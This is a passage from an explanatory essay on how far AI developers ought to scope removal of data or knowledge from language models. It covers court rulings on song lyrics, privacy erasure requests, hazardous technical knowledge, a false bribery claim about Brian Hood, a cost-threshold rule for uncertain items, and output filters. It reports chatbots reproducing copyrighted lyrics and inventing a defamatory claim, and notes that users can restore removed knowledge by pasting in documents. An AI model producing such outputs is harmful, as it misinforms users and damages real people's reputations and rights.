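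The OpenAI ruling is also not final. Hogan Lovells' case tracker *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists an appeal at the Munich Higher Regional Court, and *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de, says the appeal was still open on 31 July 2026. On the same day, LG München I (2026) ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno, again with separate orders for the model and its outputs, but that judgment isn't final either. The CJEU is considering a related Hungarian case about Google's chatbot. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* records an Advocate General's opinion that chatbots may infringe publishers' rights when they reuse press articles in real time.

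### A private person's data

Triantafillou and colleagues treat erasure requests from individuals as example-level removal. This fits cases where a person objects that a company used their data without consent. Bogen and colleagues note that it may then not matter if the model can still infer something about the person from data that others agreed to share. The right to erasure under the General Data Protection Regulation has exceptions for purposes such as freedom of expression and some research.

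If someone's address appears on five websites and they want a chatbot to stop giving it out, the developer has to deal with every copy, including those the requester never found. The concept is narrow because it is one fact about one person.

European regulators have disagreed about whether a model itself holds personal data. In a 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models store none, so people can demand erasure from a system's inputs and outputs but not from the model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a stricter view in Opinion 28/2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract those data or obtain them through queries is insignificant, taking into account all the means people are reasonably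 likely to use.

According to the Board, an authority that finds unlawful training can order the developer to delete part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, it can order deletion of the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. The Munich judges were applying copyright law, but their view that parameters can embody a text fits the Board's opinion better than Hamburg's view does. To meet the Board's standard, a developer would need evidence from repeated sampling and adversarial prompts.

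Even a simple request can have an unclear limit. Bogen and colleagues ask which pictures a developer should delete when someone wants their photographs removed from the training data. Portraits are clearly in scope, but a family photograph also belongs to the relatives in it, and in a street scene the person may be barely visible. Related information that should remain includes facts about people with the same name and, if the requester is a public official, their record in office. Removing too little can put the requester in physical danger. Namesakes, relatives and the public lose out if the developer removes too much, and they usually don't know about the request.

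### Hazardous technical knowledge

A safety team needs concept-level removal because it wants to remove an ability rather than a text. A few items are dangerous enough to delete outright, and Bogen and colleagues give the molecular structure of the smallpox virus as an example. But they point out that someone can work out formulas for toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, and removing all high-school chemistry would clearly be excessive.

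The danger also depends on the user. Someone who already has a recipe may need only one harmless-looking detail about a chemical reaction. A user can paste a deleted paper into the conversation, and the model may then reason about it as if the developer had never removed it. Defining the scope by topic is therefore unlikely to work well. A team could instead list the steps that a novice would find hardest without help, and keep general biology, diagnosis and vaccine research outside the scope.

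Leaving too much dangerous knowledge in the model may harm people who have never used it. But students, doctors and researchers lose a useful tool if too much is removed, and some of their research protects against the same dangers.

### A false statement about someone

In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had generated a false claim that he went to prison for bribery. He had actually reported the bribery. A request to forget the false claim covers every wording of it, but the model must keep the true account, which contains the same name, company and crime.

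Neither removal target fits well, because a model can combine true statements into a false one that appears nowhere in its training data, as Google's overviews did with the Munich publishers. S^full, the set of training examples that make the false claim, would then be empty, and retraining without it would change nothing. The developer needs to correct the model instead, or stop the claim from reaching users. Some privacy laws give people a right to have data corrected as well as deleted, and Bogen and colleagues mention Virginia's as an example.

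If the false statement remains, it damages the person's reputation and misinforms users. If the developer removes too much, users may lose true criticism, a loss some requesters would welcome. Not every false statement gives its subject a legal claim. GEMA also objected that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to the real songwriters. The Munich judges rejected this part of the case, partly because the effect on the songwriters' professional reputation wasn't serious enough.

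### A rule for uncertain items

In each of these cases the developer will find items that may or may not be in scope. Let p be the probability that an item is in scope, C_over the cost of wrongly removing it and C_under the cost of wrongly keeping it. Removal is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C_over. Keeping the item has an expected cost of pC_under. Removal is therefore cheaper when

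$$p>\frac{C_{\text{over}}}{C_{\text{over}}+C_{\text{under}}}$$

Suppose a safety team isn't sure whether a passage on a laboratory technique is harmful. With invented losses of 90 for wrongly keeping it and 10 for wrongly removing it, the team should remove the passage if the probability that it is harmful is above 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. At 15%, keeping the passage has an expected loss of 13.5 and removing it 8.5, so the team should remove it even though it is probably harmless.

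Suppose a politician wants a false claim removed, and a newspaper report may or may not repeat it. If wrongly removing the report does 40 units of harm and wrongly keeping it does 10, the developer should remove it only if the probability that it repeats the claim is above 40/(40 + 10), or 80%. At a probability of 70%, the expected harm is 12 from removing the report and 7 from keeping it, so the developer should keep it even though it is probably in scope.

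The Challenger request shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. After three examples, the earlier calculation gave a probability of one half that the shuttle's first flight was in scope. A developer with the 10% threshold would remove the flight, while one with the 80% threshold would keep it. After a fourth example, the probability fell to 1 in 11, or about 9%, so both would keep it.

The rule assumes that the developer can remove an item cleanly, which a change to the weights seldom achieves. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability s and in any case does damage worth D to other knowledge. The threshold then becomes

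$$p>\frac{C_{\text{over}}+D/s}{C_{\text{over}}+C_{\text{under}}}$$

If the method works half the time and does damage worth 10, the threshold for the laboratory passage rises from 10% to 30%, so the team should leave the passage alone if it has a 15% chance of being in scope. If the damage is 45, the threshold reaches 100%, and trying to remove the passage isn't worthwhile even if it is certainly in scope.

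### Costs that fall on different people

The rule adds up the harm to everyone, so it can produce results that many people would reject. Suppose a chatbot gives out an address that is 60% likely to be a requester's home and otherwise belongs to a shop whose owner has the same name. Wrongly keeping the address does 90 units of harm to the requester. Wrongly removing it does 0.01 units to each of the shop's 20,000 customers, or 200 in total. The threshold for removal is 200/290, about 69%, so under the rule the developer should keep the address, which exposes the requester to a serious danger to spare each customer a moment's inconvenience.

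The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that small burdens on many people shouldn't add up to outweigh a grave burden on one. A developer who agrees could compare only the largest individual loss on each side. The shop's owner might lose 30 in business, so the threshold is 30/120, or 25%, and the address should be removed. This seems a better answer here, but someone still has to decide which burdens are too small to add up.

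Developers' own costs can also differ greatly from everyone else's. The Munich orders carry the usual German fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. If wrongly removing a lawful quotation costs OpenAI perhaps €50 in lost custom, and it counts only its own costs, its threshold for removal would be a 0.02% chance of a violation. It would then remove almost anything that resembled the lyrics.

Another objection is that people's rights shouldn't depend on such sums at all. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, meaning that a gain in general welfare doesn't normally justify overriding them. The Munich judges reasoned similarly. When OpenAI argued that the ban would harm education, science and research, the judges replied that third parties' interests count only indirectly. They noted that other companies offer such models and that OpenAI could buy a licence. They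 left open whether disproportionate harm could ever be a defence to a copyright injunction.

It is more sensible to let rights settle the clear cases than to treat violating a right as an infinite harm. The developer removes the requester's confirmed home address however much that inconveniences others, and keeps a lawful news report even if the requester badly wants it gone. Weighing the harms of wrongly keeping and wrongly removing an item is then useful when the item may or may not fall under the right. If wrongly keeping an item counted as an infinite harm, the threshold would be zero, and the developer would have to remove anything with the slightest chance of being in scope. If readers also have a right to lawful information, both harms would be infinite and the formula would give no answer.

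### Starting narrow or starting broad

There is a good case for starting with a narrow scope when a request concerns a person or a work, and widening it on evidence. If the developer removes too little, the requester or a tester can find out by asking the question again. Removing too much is harder to notice, since users seldom learn why an answer is poor. The developer would have good reason to widen the scope after finding a copy of the person's address on another website, or if the requester confirmed that closely related material should also be removed.

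If the developer starts with a narrow scope, the victim may have to find and report every variant, as Künast complained. But the developer can limit the request to one address and still test for that address in many paraphrases and languages before telling the requester that it is gone.

A broad default is easier to defend when one leak could cause grave and irreversible harm. People looking for dangerous instructions will try many questions and won't report the answer that works. If the developer has published the weights, it can't take them back. Under the cost rule, a high C_under lowers the threshold, so the scope grows to include many items that are probably harmless.

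This argument depends on how much protection removal provides. If the instructions are in every university library, keeping them in the model adds little danger, so C_under is lower than it first appears. If users can easily restore the knowledge by pasting in a document, s is low and the threshold rises. Even a broad scope therefore needs a list of neighbours to keep, which the developer should test as carefully as the dangerous material.

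### Filtering outputs instead

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and filter the system's answers according to a stated scope. A filter affects only the answers it blocks and leaves the model's other knowledge intact, so D is close to zero. The developer can log each blocked answer and quickly lift a mistaken block.

Search engines in Europe already remove some links only from certain searches. In 2019 the CJEU considered requests to remove links from Google's results for searches on a person's name. As Bogen and colleagues describe the ruling, Google had to suppress the links in the EU but didn't necessarily have to delete the underlying data. The scope is clear because it depends on the search, so someone may still find a delisted article by searching for the event it covers instead of the person's name.

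A filter can also be much too broad. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever it was about to write "Brian Hood". This blocked the false claim, but also the true account of Hood as a whistleblower and any answer about someone else with that name. A filter that checks for the false claim would block fewer legitimate answers but would sometimes miss a rewording.

Filters also have to contain some information about what they block. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter probably needs training on pictures of Spiderman to recognize him. Facebook once asked people to upload their own intimate images so that it could detect copies. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without the filter.

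In the Munich case, a perfect filter would satisfy the order about outputs but not the one about copies in the model. GEMA likewise argued against Suno that the company's safeguards addressed only outputs, not what the model had memorized. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, a law firm's commentary, lists possible measures including filters, licensing and retraining.

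One reason to combine a filter with removal is that retraining is slow. California's privacy law gives a business 45 days to respond to a deletion request, which it can extend to 90, whereas OpenAI said that training a new model takes six months. A developer could filter an address within days and leave the source documents out of the next training run. For hazardous knowledge, a filter could cover borderline topics while a change to the weights removes the most dangerous steps. For a false statement with no source in the training data, a filter or a correction may be the only options.

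### Who decides, and what they should record

The requester has to state the purpose, because nobody else knows it. But a person who benefits from wide removal shouldn't be the only one to decide how far it extends. A politician who wants a false bribery claim removed may be glad to see true reports disappear with it. The developer isn't neutral either, since the threat of a fine gives it a reason to remove too much.

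The requester could reasonably give the purpose and examples, the developer could propose a scope, and someone independent could settle disputes over information closely related to the examples. A data protection authority could do this for personal data, and a court for copyright or defamation. For hazardous knowledge, the developer could ask outside scientists, including some who need the knowledge for medicine. Developers should also publish a general description of each scope where this is safe, so that people affected by the loss of information can object.

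Bogen and colleagues recommend judging developers by whether they took reasonable steps, since no method gives perfect results. German law partly allows for this, because courts fine a company for breaching an injunction only if it was at fault. A written record would help a developer prove what it did. In the following invented example, a woman wants a chatbot to stop giving out her home address.

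| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent strangers from finding her home |
| Examples received | Two chatbot answers, which she found by asking about her own name |
| In scope | The address in any wording or language, and directions to it |
| Must survive | Her published articles, her employer's address, people with the same name |
| Assumed costs | 90 for wrongly keeping an item, 10 for wrongly removing it; threshold 10% |
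| Uncertain item | An article that names her street; 40% likely to be in scope, so remove |
| Method | Filter now; leave the source pages out of the next training run |
| Tests | 200 questions about the address, 100 answers to each; 200 questions about near neighbours |
| Decision | Named reviewer, with the reasons and a way to appeal |
| Next review | Before the release of each new model |

The developer has to restrict access to such a record, since it contains the address that the woman wants to hide. It also has to keep the record after it stops using the model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025 and had introduced GPT-5 by the time the Munich judges ruled on GPT-4, more than six months after the withdrawal. The order names GPT-4 and GPT-4o as examples but forbids copies of the lyrics in language models generally, so OpenAI would have to check their successors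 too. With a record of the scope, a developer can repeat the tests on each new model without working out again what the requester meant.
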